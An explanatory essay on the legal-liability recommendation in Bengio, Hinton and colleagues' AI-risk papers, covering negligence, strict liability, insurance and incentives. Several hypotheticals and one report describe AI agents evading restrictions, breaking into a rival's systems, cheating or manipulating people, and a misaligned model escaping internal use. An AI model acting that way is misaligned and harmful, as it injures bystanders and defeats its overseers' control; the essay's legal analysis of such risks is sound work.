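# The liability recommendation in "Managing extreme AI risks amid rapid progress"

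## The two papers, their authors and the legal terms

*Managing AI Risks in an Era of Rapid Progress* (October 2023), by Yoshua Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton and 22 colleagues, is a short paper on the dangers of advanced AI and what companies and governments should do about them. One sentence recommends that regulators hold the developers and owners of the most powerful AI systems "legally accountable for harms from their models that can be reasonably foreseen and prevented". Bengio and Hinton are machine learning researchers who have both won the Turing Award, the highest prize in computing. A longer, revised version of the paper appeared in *Science* in May 2024 and kept the recommendation, with some changes of wording.

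The systems in question are what the authors call AI "at the frontier", the few most powerful models, which companies train on billion-dollar supercomputers. The authors expect these models to have the most hazardous and least predictable abilities. They wanted regulators to avoid undue bureaucracy for small, predictable models and academic research.

Very little of the text is about liability. Much of it describes risks, from large-scale cybercrime to an irreversible loss of human control over AI systems. The proposal that made headlines was that major technology companies and public funders should spend at least a third of their AI research and development budgets on safety and ethical use.

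### From preprint to *Science*

The text came out on Tuesday 24 October 2023. Mukherjee (2023) reported in *Nobel laureate among group of top scientists to pen letter* that the release came a week before the first international AI Safety Summit, which opened on 1 November at Bletchley Park in England. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley and one of the authors, told TIME that governments had by then accepted that the risks were real and were asking AI researchers what to do; the paper was an answer to that question. According to BetaKit's *Hinton, Bengio, among 24 expert signatories with policy-focused AI recommendations*, a policy supplement released with the paper included protection for whistleblowers, licensing and a registry for AI systems, and a power for regulators to audit development and pause it if necessary.

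On 26 October the authors posted the paper on arXiv, a server where researchers share work before peer review. They posted a revision on 12 November, after the summit. After the first release, they added a few phrases to the governance section but did not change the liability sentence.

The peer-reviewed version, *Managing extreme AI risks amid rapid progress* (2024), by Bengio, Hinton and colleagues, was also timed for a summit. It came out online on 20 May 2024, the day before the second one opened in Seoul. In the accompanying University of Oxford press release, *World leaders still need to wake up to AI risks*, the authors complained that governments had done too little in the six months since Bletchley, and one of them, Philip Torr, called for a move "from vague proposals to concrete commitments". The *Science* paper cites steps that governments had taken, including the declaration that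 countries signed at Bletchley, an American executive order on AI from October 2023 and the European Union's AI Act, but the authors judged them inadequate for the pace of change that many experts expected.

### Who signed

Most of the authors are computer scientists. Besides Bengio and Hinton, they include Andrew Yao, China's first Turing Award winner; Dawn Song, who works on AI security and privacy; and Russell, co-author of the standard textbook on AI. Trevor Darrell, a specialist in computer vision, joined for the *Science* paper as the twenty-fifth author. Computer scientists can inform a legal proposal by explaining what a developer is able to foresee, including how models fail, which tests would catch the failures, and which failures nobody yet knows how to test for. That knowledge is useful for a rule about harms that someone could have foreseen and prevented, but it doesn't cover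 how courts assign blame or set damages.

The group included three people whom the University of Oxford describes as "AI legal scholars and social scientists". Gillian Hadfield directed an institute for technology and society at the University of Toronto, Lan Xue heads Tsinghua University's institute for the international governance of AI, and Qiqi Gao works at the East China University of Political Science and Law. The two papers cite work by Hadfield and Xue that is mostly about designing regulation rather than about lawsuits. For instance, Hadfield co-wrote a proposal for a national registry of large AI models, and Xue wrote about "agile governance", the problem of regulating an industry that changes faster than its rules.

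Daniel Kahneman's name probably carried the most weight outside computing. He was a psychologist with a Nobel prize in economics, and according to Princeton University's *Daniel Kahneman, pioneering behavioral psychologist, Nobel laureate and 'giant in the field'* (2024), his research "changed our understanding of how people think and make decisions". Whether a threat of lawsuits changes what managers do is partly a question about decision-making, but there is no sign that Kahneman had any particular role in the liability passage. He died on 27 March 2024, less than two months before publication. A reply written on the authors' behalf, under JanB's Alignment Forum post of the *Science* paper, defended keeping his name on it. The writer recalled, with some hesitation, that the other authors had not had another round of approval for the final edits either. If so, they all approved a slightly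 earlier draft, which is a small reason not to rely too heavily on any one word of the published version.

Several of the authors have had ties to industry, although one co-author, commenting under an online copy of Bengio and colleagues' preprint, said one of its attractions was that it had "no participation from industry". According to the acknowledgments in *Science*, Shai Shalev-Shwartz is chief technology officer of Mobileye, which makes driver-assistance technology, and Hadfield was a senior policy adviser to OpenAI from 2018 to 2023. When the preprint came out, TIME noted that Pieter Abbeel was co-founder, president and chief scientist of the robotics company Covariant.ai. Hinton had left Google only that May.

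The co-author's remark is fair if it means that no AI company took part as a company, but some authors did have commercial positions. These ties seem an unlikely motive for the liability recommendation, since a rule confined to frontier AI would fall on firms like OpenAI and Google and not obviously on Mobileye or Covariant. Russell's description to TIME, "reasonably free of influence from vested interests", was more modest.

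### What a consensus paper can show

The authors called the preprint a "short consensus paper", and Russell used the same term for the version in *Science*. Several news outlets mistook the preprint for an open letter, and TIME printed a correction. The mistake is understandable because a consensus paper, like an open letter, records that the people named agree on a set of statements. These authors came from the United States, China, Canada, Europe and Israel, and worked in different fields, so their agreement gives legislators some evidence that holding developers accountable is not a fringe demand among people who know the technology well.

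"Managing extreme AI risks amid rapid progress" gives legislators no evidence on whether liability works. It does not compare industries under different liability rules, examine court cases, or estimate how much more developers would spend on safety if they expected to be sued. In the preprint, the sentence on liability has no citation. Peer review at *Science* could not make up for this, because the reviewers had no such evidence to check.

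Agreement among twenty-five people also doesn't show agreement across the field. *Managing Extreme AI Risks Amid Rapid Progress* mentions "a lack of consensus" about how to manage extreme risks from AI in its abstract. The signatories agreed to a package of recommendations, so someone who cared a great deal about the safety research budget and only mildly about lawsuits would have signed the same document as someone with the opposite priorities.

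### An earlier call for liability

The idea was in circulation before any of them signed. In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with catastrophic risks, published an open letter calling for a pause of at least six months in the training of the most powerful AI systems. On 12 April it published *Policymaking in the Pause* (2023), a brief on what governments should do in the meantime. Liability was the fourth of its seven recommendations. The institute worried that AI systems behave in ways their developers do not fully understand and end up in uses nobody planned for, so that after an accident it may be very unclear whether the developer, the company deploying the system, its owner or the user is at fault.

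The institute proposed making developers of general-purpose AI "strictly liable" for the resulting harm. Where a developer had authorised a deployment, even implicitly, it also wanted "joint and several" liability for the developer and the deployer, which means that a victim can collect the whole sum from either of them. The brief opens with quotations from Bengio and Russell, among others, about slowing down and understanding the systems better, but none of them endorses strict liability. The sentence that the two men signed in October does not contain the word "strict".

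### The legal terms, with a burnt barn

Suppose a town hires a company to put on a fireworks display. One rocket flies low, lands on a farmer's barn and burns it down. The farmer wants the company to pay.

**Liability** is the legal duty to answer for harm, usually by paying the injured person money, called damages. Such claims belong to tort law. The Congressional Research Service's *Introduction to Tort Law* (2023) defines a tort as an act or omission that causes legally recognised harm to persons or property. It describes American law, which most commentators on AI liability also have in mind, whereas Bengio and colleagues addressed governments in general. What the injured person has to prove depends on which kind of liability applies.

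Under **negligence**, the farmer must show that the company failed to take reasonable care, for example because its crew ignored a wind warning or set up the launching tubes too close to the farm. If the crew did everything a careful crew would have done and a freak gust blew the rocket off course, the farmer bears the loss. The law professor Gabriel Weil argued in Noema that AI developers are broadly in this position now, liable only if they skipped a well-established precaution and the victim can prove that it would have prevented the injury. He thought a company that had done all the standard testing before a release would probably not have to pay if a user later bypassed the model's safeguards and did damage with it.

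**Foreseeability** is part of deciding what reasonable care required. A harm is foreseeable if a reasonable person in the company's position would have recognized harm of that kind as a possible result. The crew need not have predicted that this rocket would hit this barn. It is enough that a careful crew would worry about a fire somewhere downwind. If the noise had instead frightened a horse several miles away, and the horse had bolted and wrecked a greenhouse, a court might well decide that nobody could have been expected to plan for that.

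The farmer must also prove **causation**. Courts usually start by asking whether the barn would have burnt down but for what the company did wrong (the "but for" test). If faulty wiring had set the barn alight ten minutes before the rocket landed, the claim would fail even if the crew had been careless. The type of loss can also matter. The Congressional Research Service notes that courts have generally been less willing to hear negligence claims for purely economic losses, such as lost revenue, so a café that lost an evening's custom because fire engines blocked the road would have a weaker case than the farmer.

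**Strict liability** applies however careful the defendant was. If the law puts fireworks displays in the same class as blasting with explosives, a company whose rocket sets fire to a farmer's barn pays for it even if its crew made no mistake. The usual reason is that some activities stay dangerous however carefully people carry them out, and Future of Life Institute's *Holding AI Companies Accountable for Catastrophic Harm* (2026), a summary of model legislation, puts frontier AI development among them. The farmer still has to show that the rocket caused the fire, and lawmakers can add further limits, including a foreseeability requirement, without turning the rule into a negligence rule. The same model legislation makes a developer that publishes its model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained model, which let others run and modify it) strictly liable for later catastrophic harm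 only if that harm was reasonably foreseeable.

**Product liability** would let the farmer sue whoever sold the rocket. The Congressional Research Service treats it as a prominent example of strict liability, because the injured person does not have to prove that the seller was careless. The farmer must still prove that the defendant sold the rocket and was in the business of selling such things, that the rocket was already defective when sold, and that the defect caused the fire. A fuse cut too short is clearly a defect. It is much less clear what counts as a defect in an AI model that gives good answers to nearly everyone and a disastrous one to somebody with bad intentions. In a separate model bill on product liability, also from 2026, the Future of Life Institute argues that existing law developed around tangible goods and has given inconsistent results for software and AI.

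All of these rules apply after the barn has burned. **Regulation** applies earlier. The town requires a permit, sets a minimum distance from buildings, and sends an inspector who can stop the show before anyone lights a fuse. Liability can also prevent harm, because a company that expects to pay for burnt barns has a reason to move its launching tubes without an inspector telling it to. Authors in Lawfare argue that, in the same way, the prospect of a judgment or a costly settlement could push frontier AI developers towards safer practice. The Institute for Law & AI's *Draft Report of the Joint California Policy Working Group* (2025), a set of comments on a state report, lists as an advantage that liability gives companies a general reason to act reasonably without prescribing the exact steps, which suits a field where officials may not know the right steps.

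Compensation after harm occurs cannot undo deaths, and the threat of being sued can also make risks harder to find. Ramakrishnan, in a law review article on tort law and frontier AI, warns that this threat can discourage developers from investigating and disclosing poorly understood risks, even though society relies on them to find those risks. An inspector with a right of entry depends less on the company's willingness to investigate. Bengio and colleagues recommend both approaches. They put the liability sentence in a paragraph about safety standards, next to proposals for registering frontier systems and for giving regulators access to test them before release.

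## What the recommendation says, phrase by phrase

In October 2023, in the November revision and in *Science*, Bengio and colleagues wanted frontier AI developers and owners held accountable for "harms from their models that can be reasonably foreseen and prevented". In *Science*, they also asked regulators, just before that phrase, to "clarify legal responsibilities arising from existing liability frameworks", and just after it they included "harms that foreseeably arise from deploying powerful AI systems whose behavior they cannot predict".

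A smaller change was the addition of the word "liability", which does not appear in the preprint's main text. The 2023 wording did not commit Bengio and colleagues to lawsuits for compensation, because a fine or a criminal charge would also hold a company "legally accountable". In *Science* the next sentence begins with "Liability", and elsewhere in the paper they want governments to hold developers liable for safety claims that turn out to be false. By 2024, then, they probably had compensation in mind. They did not explain the changes in the paper. The preprint's web page also linked to their policy supplement, so they may have written more on the subject than appears in the two papers.

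### "Regulators"

Regulators do not normally decide who is liable for harm. In the United States, judges built most of tort law case by case, and legislatures change it by statute. An agency can write safety rules, fine a company or withdraw its licence, but it usually cannot give injured people a new right to sue. "Managing extreme AI risks amid rapid progress" addresses many countries at once and probably uses "regulators" loosely to mean government in general.

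"Clarify" is an easier job for an agency, which could publish a testing standard that courts then use to measure reasonable care. Other questions need a court or legislature to settle them. Ramakrishnan notes in *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence* that no American state court has clearly decided whether software is a product or a service, and product liability may depend on the answer.

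People who work on these questions disagree about who should act. *Tort Liability and Governance for Artificial Intelligence* (Saunders-Medina, 2025) summarises a panel that RAND, a non-profit research organisation, held in October 2024 with speakers from law, insurance and technology. Participants liked the flexibility of courts but noted that judges often lack technical expertise, act only after harm has occurred, and may rule differently in different states. Regulators can set clear rules in advance, but participants doubted that Congress would move quickly.

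Gabriel Weil, a law professor, thinks existing negligence law is too lenient on AI developers and wants courts to impose strict liability without waiting for a statute. In *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence* (2024), he lists measures that would need legislation, such as compulsory liability insurance or a credible announcement of the stricter rule before the first case arises.

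### "Developers and owners"

A developer trains the model. The authors do not define "owner", but the word most likely means a company that holds the rights to a model, since the sentence later refers to "their models". That would include a firm that buys a finished model from the company that trained it. It might also include a parent company, which would matter if a large technology group kept its AI laboratory in a subsidiary with few assets. It is much less likely to include shareholders, because company law generally protects them from having to pay their company's debts, and the authors would presumably have mentioned that protection if they wanted to remove it.

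The phrase covers developers and owners but does not mention businesses that build services on someone else's model. A hospital that runs a diagnostic tool built on another company's model may be neither developer nor owner. The participants in Saunders-Medina's summary expected app creators, deployers and end users to carry different degrees of liability. Bengio and colleagues do not exempt the hospital, but they do not explain how to divide liability.

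### "From their models"

A model can do damage by its own actions, or a person can use it to do damage. The authors surely meant both, because they describe criminal and terrorist uses of AI among the risks and want standards that prevent "recklessness and misuse". RAND's *U.S. Tort Liability for Large-Scale Artificial Intelligence Damages*, a 2024 primer that Ramakrishnan wrote with Gregory Smith and Conor Downey, also covers both.

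American courts often limit even negligence claims against sellers of ordinary products that customers misuse. A car dealer, for example, has no duty to check that a buyer has a driving licence. Ramakrishnan thinks AI may need some similar limits, but he rejects the view, which he attributes to some people in the industry, that the developer of a general-purpose model should never be liable for its misuse. It isn't clear from either paper when Bengio and colleagues would hold developers liable for misuse.

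It is unclear whether "their" covers a copy that the developer no longer controls. A thief controls a stolen model, but the developer's poor security may have made the theft possible. Authors in Lawfare count negligent development, storage and release of an AI system as grounds for liability under existing American law.

### "Reasonably foreseen and prevented"

The phrase closely resembles the test for negligence, which also combines foreseeability with reasonable care. Neither paper names a legal standard, so reading the phrase as a negligence standard is an inference, though a fairly safe one.

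The word "prevented" is mainly what separates the recommendation from strict liability. A foreseeability requirement is compatible with strict liability. Under the version Weil defends in *Your AI Breaks It?*, a company would pay only for foreseeable harms that arise from the inherent danger of what it does. But strict liability would make a fireworks company pay for a barn its fireworks burned down even if no precaution could have saved it, and the recommendation as worded would not.

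"Reasonably" presumably applies to both verbs. A developer could prevent a lot of harm by having an engineer read every answer before the user sees it. No court would expect that, and the authors probably wouldn't either.

Bengio and colleagues do not say who would have to prove what in a liability case. In a negligence case the victim must normally show what the company did wrong, which is hard when the evidence is on the company's servers. Elsewhere in the *Science* paper they put the burden of proof on developers, but for safety cases, the structured arguments that a developer would submit to show that its plans keep risks within acceptable limits. They do not extend the idea to lawsuits.

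### Systems "whose behavior they cannot predict"

At first sight the addition in *Science* looks contradictory. How can a developer foresee harm from behaviour that it cannot predict?

Suppose the fireworks company buys a batch of rockets with badly fitted fins, so that each may veer off in any direction. Anyone can foresee that launching fifty of them beside a farm may start a fire, even though nobody can predict where a given rocket will land. The company cannot excuse itself by saying it didn't know where the rockets would go, because it knew they were unpredictable when it launched them.

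An AI developer may be in the same position. It might know from testing that an agent, a system that carries out tasks on its own, sometimes gets around restrictions, but not know which one the agent will get around next. According to Bengio and colleagues, tests can sometimes show that a model has a dangerous ability but cannot reliably show that it lacks one. Without the new clause, a developer might use this uncertainty as a defence, which would be stronger if it understood its own model less.

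Whether the clause amounts to strict liability depends on what "prevented" means when the only way to avoid the harm was not to deploy the model. One could argue that every such harm was preventable, since the developer could always have chosen not to deploy. The developer would then pay for all harm of a foreseeable kind, however careful it had been, which is effectively strict liability. Or a court could decide whether deploying was reasonable, given the model's benefits and the remaining risk. The developer of a very useful model with a small remaining risk would then not pay.

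The grammar favours the second interpretation, because "including" makes the new harms a subset of the harms that a developer can reasonably foresee *and prevent*. But the added words repeat only the foreseeability requirement, and a single word is a weak basis for a legal standard.

Courts can already treat a decision to go ahead with an activity as negligent. Ramakrishnan cites *Bolton v Stone*, an English case from 1951 in which a ball hit out of a cricket ground injured a woman on the road. Lord Reid wrote that if cricket could not be played on a ground without creating a substantial risk, "it should not be played there at all". The woman lost because balls so rarely left the ground. In *Lance v. Wyeth* (2014), Pennsylvania's supreme court held that a drug company breaches its duty of care if it sells a drug that it knows, or should know, is too harmful for anyone to use. Neither case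 imposes strict liability, since the defendant can still win if the risk was small enough or worth taking.

### Four test cases

Suppose a developer releases a model after its own testers have got past the safeguards, and a gang then gets past the same safeguards and uses the model to run thousands of scams. This harm falls within the recommendation's wording, even without the addition in *Science*, because the developer foresaw the failure and could have repaired the safeguards, restricted access or waited. Existing American law may be more lenient. Weil thinks that standard testing would probably protect the developer even if its engineers knew that the safeguards were unlikely to hold. Ramakrishnan thinks that much depends on the ability the criminal used. If a model teaches coding so well that a novice goes on to empty a stranger's crypto wallet, he does not think the developer should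 be liable simply for having released it. The practitioners on the panel that Saunders-Medina summarized expected developers to face wider duties to prevent foreseeable misuse, and thought that lawsuits over cyberattacks could shift from the company that suffered the breach to the developer of the AI, though courts don't have to follow their forecasts.

In the second case, an agent that manages deliveries for a supermarket breaks into the controls of a rival's cold store and spoils the stock. Tests had shown that the agent sometimes broke into other systems when it fell behind, but nobody had considered that it might target refrigeration. The clause about unpredictable behaviour fits this case well. Ordinary negligence law would probably lead to the same result, because it usually matters more whether the kind of harm was foreseeable than whether the way it happened was.

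The result could be different if the agent had cheated a customer out of money instead. Ramakrishnan finds that the customer might have no claim against a careless developer, because negligence law seldom covers purely financial loss. He calls this the "remedial black-hole problem". He proposes that courts recognise a duty to take care not to release agents that do things that would be torts or crimes if a person did them. Bengio and colleagues refer to "harms" without specifying a kind, which is broader than what American negligence law now covers.

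It is also unclear whether "deploying" includes use inside the developer's company. This matters in practice because Ramakrishnan reports that a misaligned model has already escaped from the frontier AI company that was using it internally and caused mischief outside.

In the next case, a developer publishes a model's weights, and a stranger downloads them, trains away the model's refusals and uses the result for a cyberattack. The developer could foresee this but could prevent it only before publication, because nobody can recall the copies. The case therefore depends on whether releasing the weights was reasonable. Weil thinks a developer could plausibly be liable for harm done with a "somewhat modified" copy. He does not think anyone could sue it for a less direct effect, such as helping competitors catch up, which pushes the leading companies into careless releases.

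Retraining can cause harm even when it is well-intentioned. Ramakrishnan imagines a university that carelessly adapts a model to diagnose rare diseases, causing a wrong diagnosis. He finds it hard to believe that any court would make the original developer pay, unless the developer had some reason to distrust the university. At some point a retrained model is no longer the developer's in any useful sense, and the phrase "their models" doesn't specify where that point is.

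Finally, suppose that the tone of an AI voice assistant disrupts one make of hearing implant, and a user falls down the stairs. Because nobody had any reason to expect this, the developer would not be liable under the recommendation's wording, or under Weil's form of strict liability, which also covers only foreseeable harm. Admitting that it cannot predict its model would not make the developer liable, though the user's lawyer might argue that this amounts to foreseeing that anything might happen. If "somebody may get hurt somehow" were enough, every harm would be foreseeable and the word "foreseeably" would exclude nothing.

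### Weil's argument for strict liability

Weil would add training and deploying frontier AI to the "abnormally dangerous" activities that already carry strict liability, such as blasting with dynamite or keeping a pet tiger, because nobody yet knows how to make such systems reliably safe. Even with the best safeguards available, a developer's model might still help someone shut down a city's power grid. The responsible choice might be to wait for better safeguards, but a company that must pay for harm only when it has skipped an accepted precaution has little financial reason to wait.

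Weil's main objection to negligence is that courts ask narrow questions. If a man runs someone over in a large SUV, the court will ask whether he was speeding, texting or drunk. It won't consider whether he needed such a big car or whether the trip was worth the risk to other people. Weil expects courts to treat AI the same way, examining the developer's precautions but not the decision to build and release the model.

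He replies to the complaint that strict liability would hold back innovation by arguing that if a system's benefits exceed its harms, the developer and its customers can afford to pay for the harms. Liability would slow innovation only where the expected harm came close to the benefits, and he thinks society should want caution in those cases.

Compensation cannot work for a disaster that would bankrupt any company, so Weil adds punitive damages for near misses. If an AI system struggling to recruit patients for a drug trial manipulated people into joining, and some suffered terrible side effects, he would charge the company for those injuries and also for the risk that the same flaw could have caused an uninsurable catastrophe. If there were 1,000 such near misses for every catastrophe, punitive damages could account for a disaster 1,000 times larger than the biggest insurable loss, but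 with ten near misses, only one ten times larger. Weil accepts that the scheme works badly if near misses are rare, as they might be with a system that behaves well until it can do serious damage.

### The defence of a fault standard

Ramakrishnan denies that negligence law is as narrow as the SUV example suggests. People tolerate a driver's unnecessary detour, he argues, but have no similar tolerance for a company that releases an AI system despite a significant risk of dangerous behaviour. He found no case in which an AI developer argued in its defence that its model's dangerous behaviour was impossible to predict or prevent; the defendants all claimed to have taken reasonable precautions. This is modest evidence, as the first large batch of lawsuits is recent. He also concedes that courts sometimes refuse to consider whether a whole activity was too risky, so Weil's worry has some basis.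 A legislature could address much of that worry without strict liability by enacting the clause in *Science*, with "reasonably prevented" as the limit.

Ramakrishnan's strongest argument is that liability could lead developers to withhold useful abilities. A developer receives only part of the benefit its model creates, so if it must pay for all the harm, it will be too cautious. For example, if a developer is liable whenever someone uses an answer about safe doses of a common medicine to harm themselves, it has a reason to train the model to refuse such questions, even when most people ask them for good reasons. Weil would have governments subsidise beneficial kinds of AI development. Ramakrishnan answers that a general subsidy does nothing about this problem, because refusing such questions would still save the developer money.

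He sees legal obstacles too. Courts have generally applied the rule on abnormally dangerous activities to people who use dangerous things, not to those who sell them. The latest version of an influential summary of American tort law also excludes activities in common use, which powerful AI may soon be. A legislature could override both limits, but it would still have to decide which abilities are abnormally dangerous. The ability to launch a cyberattack on a power grid presumably is, but the ability to find flaws in software is useful to defenders as well as attackers.

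Bankruptcy creates a further difficulty for strict liability. In one of Ramakrishnan's examples, a company worth $5 billion might cause a $200 billion disaster. It can choose among three safety programmes:

| Programme | Cost | Remaining chance of disaster | Cost plus expected loss to the company under strict liability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Basic | $10 million | 1% | $60 million |
| Advanced | $50 million | 0.5% | $75 million |
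| Comprehensive | $200 million | 0.1% | $205 million |

The last column follows from his figures because the company can lose no more than its $5 billion. Under strict liability, the basic programme is cheapest for the company, although the comprehensive programme would reduce expected damage to the public by a further $1.8 billion. If courts instead apply negligence and accept the advanced programme as reasonable care, the company can spend $50 million on it, escape liability and be better off than with the basic programme. But if courts required the comprehensive programme, complying would cost $200 million and risking liability would have an expected cost of only $60 million, so the threat of a lawsuit would not make the company comply under negligence either.

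Ramakrishnan defends a negligence standard with reforms that courts have not yet made. Under one reform, if a chatbot encouraged a child to commit suicide, a jury could infer from that behaviour alone that the developer had been careless, and the family would not have to search the company's safety records first. In a stronger version, the developer would have to prove that it had taken reasonable care. For the worst malfunctions, that is close to strict liability, except that a developer with good evidence of its precautions could still win.

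## The argument from incentives and liability's place among the other measures

Bengio and colleagues never lay out their case for liability in one place. Put together from different parts of the two papers, it comes to roughly this:

Premise 1: AI developers compete hard with one another, and a developer can gain an edge by cutting corners on safety.

Premise 2: When this leads to an accident or a crime, much of the harm falls on other people.

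Premise 3: A developer that expects to pay for harms it could have foreseen and prevented will spend more on preventing them.

Conclusion: Governments should hold frontier developers to account for those harms.

The conclusion also assumes that the extra safety is worth what is given up for it, including useful AI that arrives late or never. Neither paper defends this assumption.

The 2023 version of "Managing extreme AI risks amid rapid progress" compared AI developers with manufacturers "releasing waste into rivers to cut costs". The *Science* version kept the point about leaving society to deal with the consequences but dropped the comparison without saying why. The argument does not need the comparison, which was slightly misleading because a factory's waste can be measured as it is released, while nobody can measure the yearly chance of an AI disaster. In their comments for the Institute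 for Law & AI, Gabriel Weil and Mackenzie Arnold prefer a comparison with carbon pricing. Governments can charge for carbon emissions as they happen, but they cannot tax a risk that they cannot measure, so the nearest equivalent for AI is to charge the developer after the harm. Weil and Arnold expect that tracing the harm to a particular system will usually be feasible.

Both papers list companies, militaries and governments among those who may cut corners. Liability would do little to stop militaries and governments from doing so, since most states restrict lawsuits against themselves.

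### Harms that customers don't notice

Trout argues in *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025) that competition sometimes encourages safety. Chatbots that invent facts annoy customers, and a company that fixed the problem would take business from its rivals, so companies work on it without any threat of a lawsuit. A precaution against a rare disaster doesn't win customers this way. Trout points to reports of leading companies rushing their tests for dangerous abilities, or running them only after release, and to OpenAI's decision to disband its team for controlling future superhuman systems. He also cites a survey in which 70% of machine learning experts wanted safety research to have a higher priority. This evidence suggests that the first premise is true, but it doesn't show how much the same companies would have spent on safety without competitors.

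The second premise needs a similar qualification. A customer who gets bad advice from a chatbot can change supplier, but someone whose bank account is emptied by an AI agent may never have dealt with the developer. In a blog post for the Institute for Law & AI, Weil describes the primary market failure in AI as one where developers and their customers get most of the benefits, while people who had no choice in the matter bear most of the risk. The incentive argument is therefore strongest for rare, severe harm to bystanders.

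Weil adds that liability alone does not solve a second problem, which is that a safety technique may cost one company a lot to discover and its competitors little to copy. A company that fears lawsuits will want the technique but may prefer to wait for someone else to find it. "Managing extreme AI risks amid rapid progress" also calls for companies and public funders to spend a third of their AI research budgets on safety, which addresses this problem more directly.

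### A worked example

Suppose, for illustration, that a developer's model has a 1% chance each year of causing a disaster that costs the public $20 billion. A precaution costing $50 million a year would cut the chance to 0.5%, reducing expected harm by $100 million a year (0.5% of $20 billion). That is twice what the precaution costs, so reasonable care requires it.

A developer that could pay the full $20 billion has good reason to take the precaution, because skipping it saves $50 million but adds $100 million in expected damages. If the developer can lose only $5 billion, like the company in Ramakrishnan's example, the precaution saves it only $25 million in expected damages (0.5% of $5 billion), so liability alone does not induce it to spend the $50 million. Lawyers call such a company judgment-proof. With these figures, the precaution pays for itself only if the developer has at least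 $10 billion to lose.

In line with the "but for" test, the $25 million counts only disasters that the precaution would have prevented. A court may be unable to tell these from disasters that would have happened anyway. If it made the $5 billion company pay for every disaster that followed a skipped precaution, the expected bill would be $50 million, the same as the cost of complying. But the victims could also lose every case, because a victim normally has to show a more than 50% chance that the precaution would have prevented the disaster. Since the precaution halves the risk, the chance is exactly 50%.

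The $20 billion figure is roughly the most that Trout estimates commercial insurers would cover for one company. Using figures from mid-2025, he concluded that Alphabet, Microsoft, Meta and Amazon could pay that amount but many start-ups could not. Anthropic was then valued at about $60 billion, and its ability to pay depended largely on whether investors would put in more money. On 19 November 2026, Anthropic ended its first day on the stock market worth about $1.75 trillion (The Straits Times, *Anthropic pulled off the biggest IPO ever*, 2026). It raised $81.3 billion in the offering (CBS News, *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO*, 2026).

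The market value roughly measures what the shareholders stand to lose, so it is the relevant number for the incentive. Victims couldn't rely on it for compensation, because the share price would probably collapse after a disaster, long before a court awarded anything. Still, a company of this size has ample reason to take the $50 million precaution.

The limit now matters mainly for smaller developers and for much larger disasters. *Healthy Insurance Markets Will Be Critical for AI Governance* (Trout, 2026) puts the cost of the coronavirus pandemic to the United States alone at roughly $16 trillion. A precaution that cut the yearly chance of a disaster that size from 1% to 0.5% would be worth $80 billion a year to the public, but at most $8.75 billion a year to a company worth $1.75 trillion.

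The third premise has a more awkward problem. Trout had earlier treated judgment-proofness as the industry's main distortion, and was surprised to conclude that the race for market share matters more. His gut feeling is that Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk of xAI would not act much differently if their companies had to keep $20 billion in cash in case of an accident. A guess about two people is weak evidence, but managers who believe that the winner of the race will decide humanity's future may well not weigh expected damages as an accountant would.

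### Insurance and punitive damages

Compulsory insurance is the standard remedy for judgment-proof companies. In the example, an insurer covering the whole $20 billion would expect to pay $200 million a year without the precaution and $100 million with it. If the premium reflects the risk, the $5 billion developer saves $100 million in premiums by spending $50 million on safety. The law has to require the insurance, because a company has little reason to buy cover for losses that would otherwise fall on its victims. Trout cites research on environmental damage that found strong evidence of the judgment-proof problem, and a study that found compulsory cover improved outcomes in oil and gas drilling.

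All of this depends on insurers charging careful companies less. Schwarcz and Wolff (2025), in *Why Liability and Insurance Won’t Save AI*, doubt that they will, because insurers failed to do it in cybersecurity. In 2012 the US Department of Homeland Security brought experts together to help the cyber insurance market grow, hoping that insurers would reward good security much as they reward sprinklers in buildings. The market grew, but insurers mostly set premiums by revenue and industry. They also relied on long questionnaires, which could show that a company encrypted its data but not whether it had done so properly. In the example, a fully insured developer that pays the same premium with or without the precaution saves nothing by taking it, whereas without insurance it would save $25 million.

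Missing data made matters worse. Companies seldom had to report cyberattacks, and insurers failed to foresee a surge in ransomware in 2019 and 2020. They then doubled or tripled many premiums. Schwarcz and Wolff (2025), in *The Limits of Regulating AI Safety Through Liability and Insurance*, add that lawyers supplied by insurers sometimes did not want investigators to record which safeguards had been in place, in case victims used the information in court. Schwarcz and Wolff expect most of these problems to be at least as bad for AI, and want governments to require reports, audits and tests instead of waiting for insurers.

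Trout's 2026 article is a direct reply. He says cyber insurers have begun to scan their clients' systems continuously and have agreed on some security measures to require of every client. Insurers can also test an AI model cheaply by attacking it, which they could never do with a nuclear reactor. Even without such tests, nuclear insurers in the 1970s estimated one serious incident per 400 years of reactor operation, which proved about right, while a government report estimated one per 20,000 years. Trout also argues that a crude premium based on the scale of deployment would slow the whole industry's race. It may do so, but it would not give any one company a reason to take the precaution in the example. Trout works for a company that sells AI insurance, though he finished the research before joining it.

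His preferred solution is a mutual, an insurer that the AI companies would own jointly, with compulsory cover if they fail to form one. Ordinary insurers are trying to exclude AI risks. CSIS's *The Insurance Industry’s Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption* (2026) cites a report that American state regulators had approved more than 80% of insurers' requests to exclude AI-related damage from corporate policies. AI Frontiers' *Making Extreme AI Risk Tradeable* suggests raising the money from investors instead, through catastrophe bonds. Investors put money into a separate legal entity and receive regular payments from the developer, but can lose their money if a defined disaster happens. Regulators could make a minimum amount of this cover a condition of a licence.

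Weil and Arnold worried about the opposite mistake, insurance without liability. Commenting in April 2025 on a draft report for California, they argued that a company that never expects to pay for harm has no reason to insure against it. If a law forced it to buy insurance anyway, the premium would no longer reflect the risk. Their argument means that insurance cannot replace the liability recommendation, but it doesn't rebut Schwarcz and Wolff, who wrote some months later. Companies did face lawsuits over data breaches, and their premiums still took little account of their security.

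The punitive damages for near misses that Weil proposes in Noema's *Your AI Breaks It You Buy It* could also help. In the example, the precaution prevents $75 million a year of expected harm that the $5 billion company would never have to pay for. If the precaution also prevented one minor incident every two years, punitive damages of $150 million per incident would make up that amount, and the company could afford them.

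### The order of the measures

Bengio and colleagues propose liability as one of several measures. In *Science*, they first call for expert government institutions that can act quickly, then for government insight into AI development through incident reporting, registration of frontier systems, whistleblower protection and access for outside auditors. They turn next to safety cases. Liability opens the following paragraph, headed "Mitigation", and is followed by measures for exceptionally capable future systems, including licences, limits on their autonomy and powers to halt development. The final measure is "if-then" commitments, in which companies promise specific safeguards if they find specific dangerous abilities, to cover the period before regulation is complete.

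"Managing extreme AI risks amid rapid progress" proposes licences and halts to development to address harms too large for any court to remedy. A regulator can refuse a licence even if the developer would be unable to pay damages.

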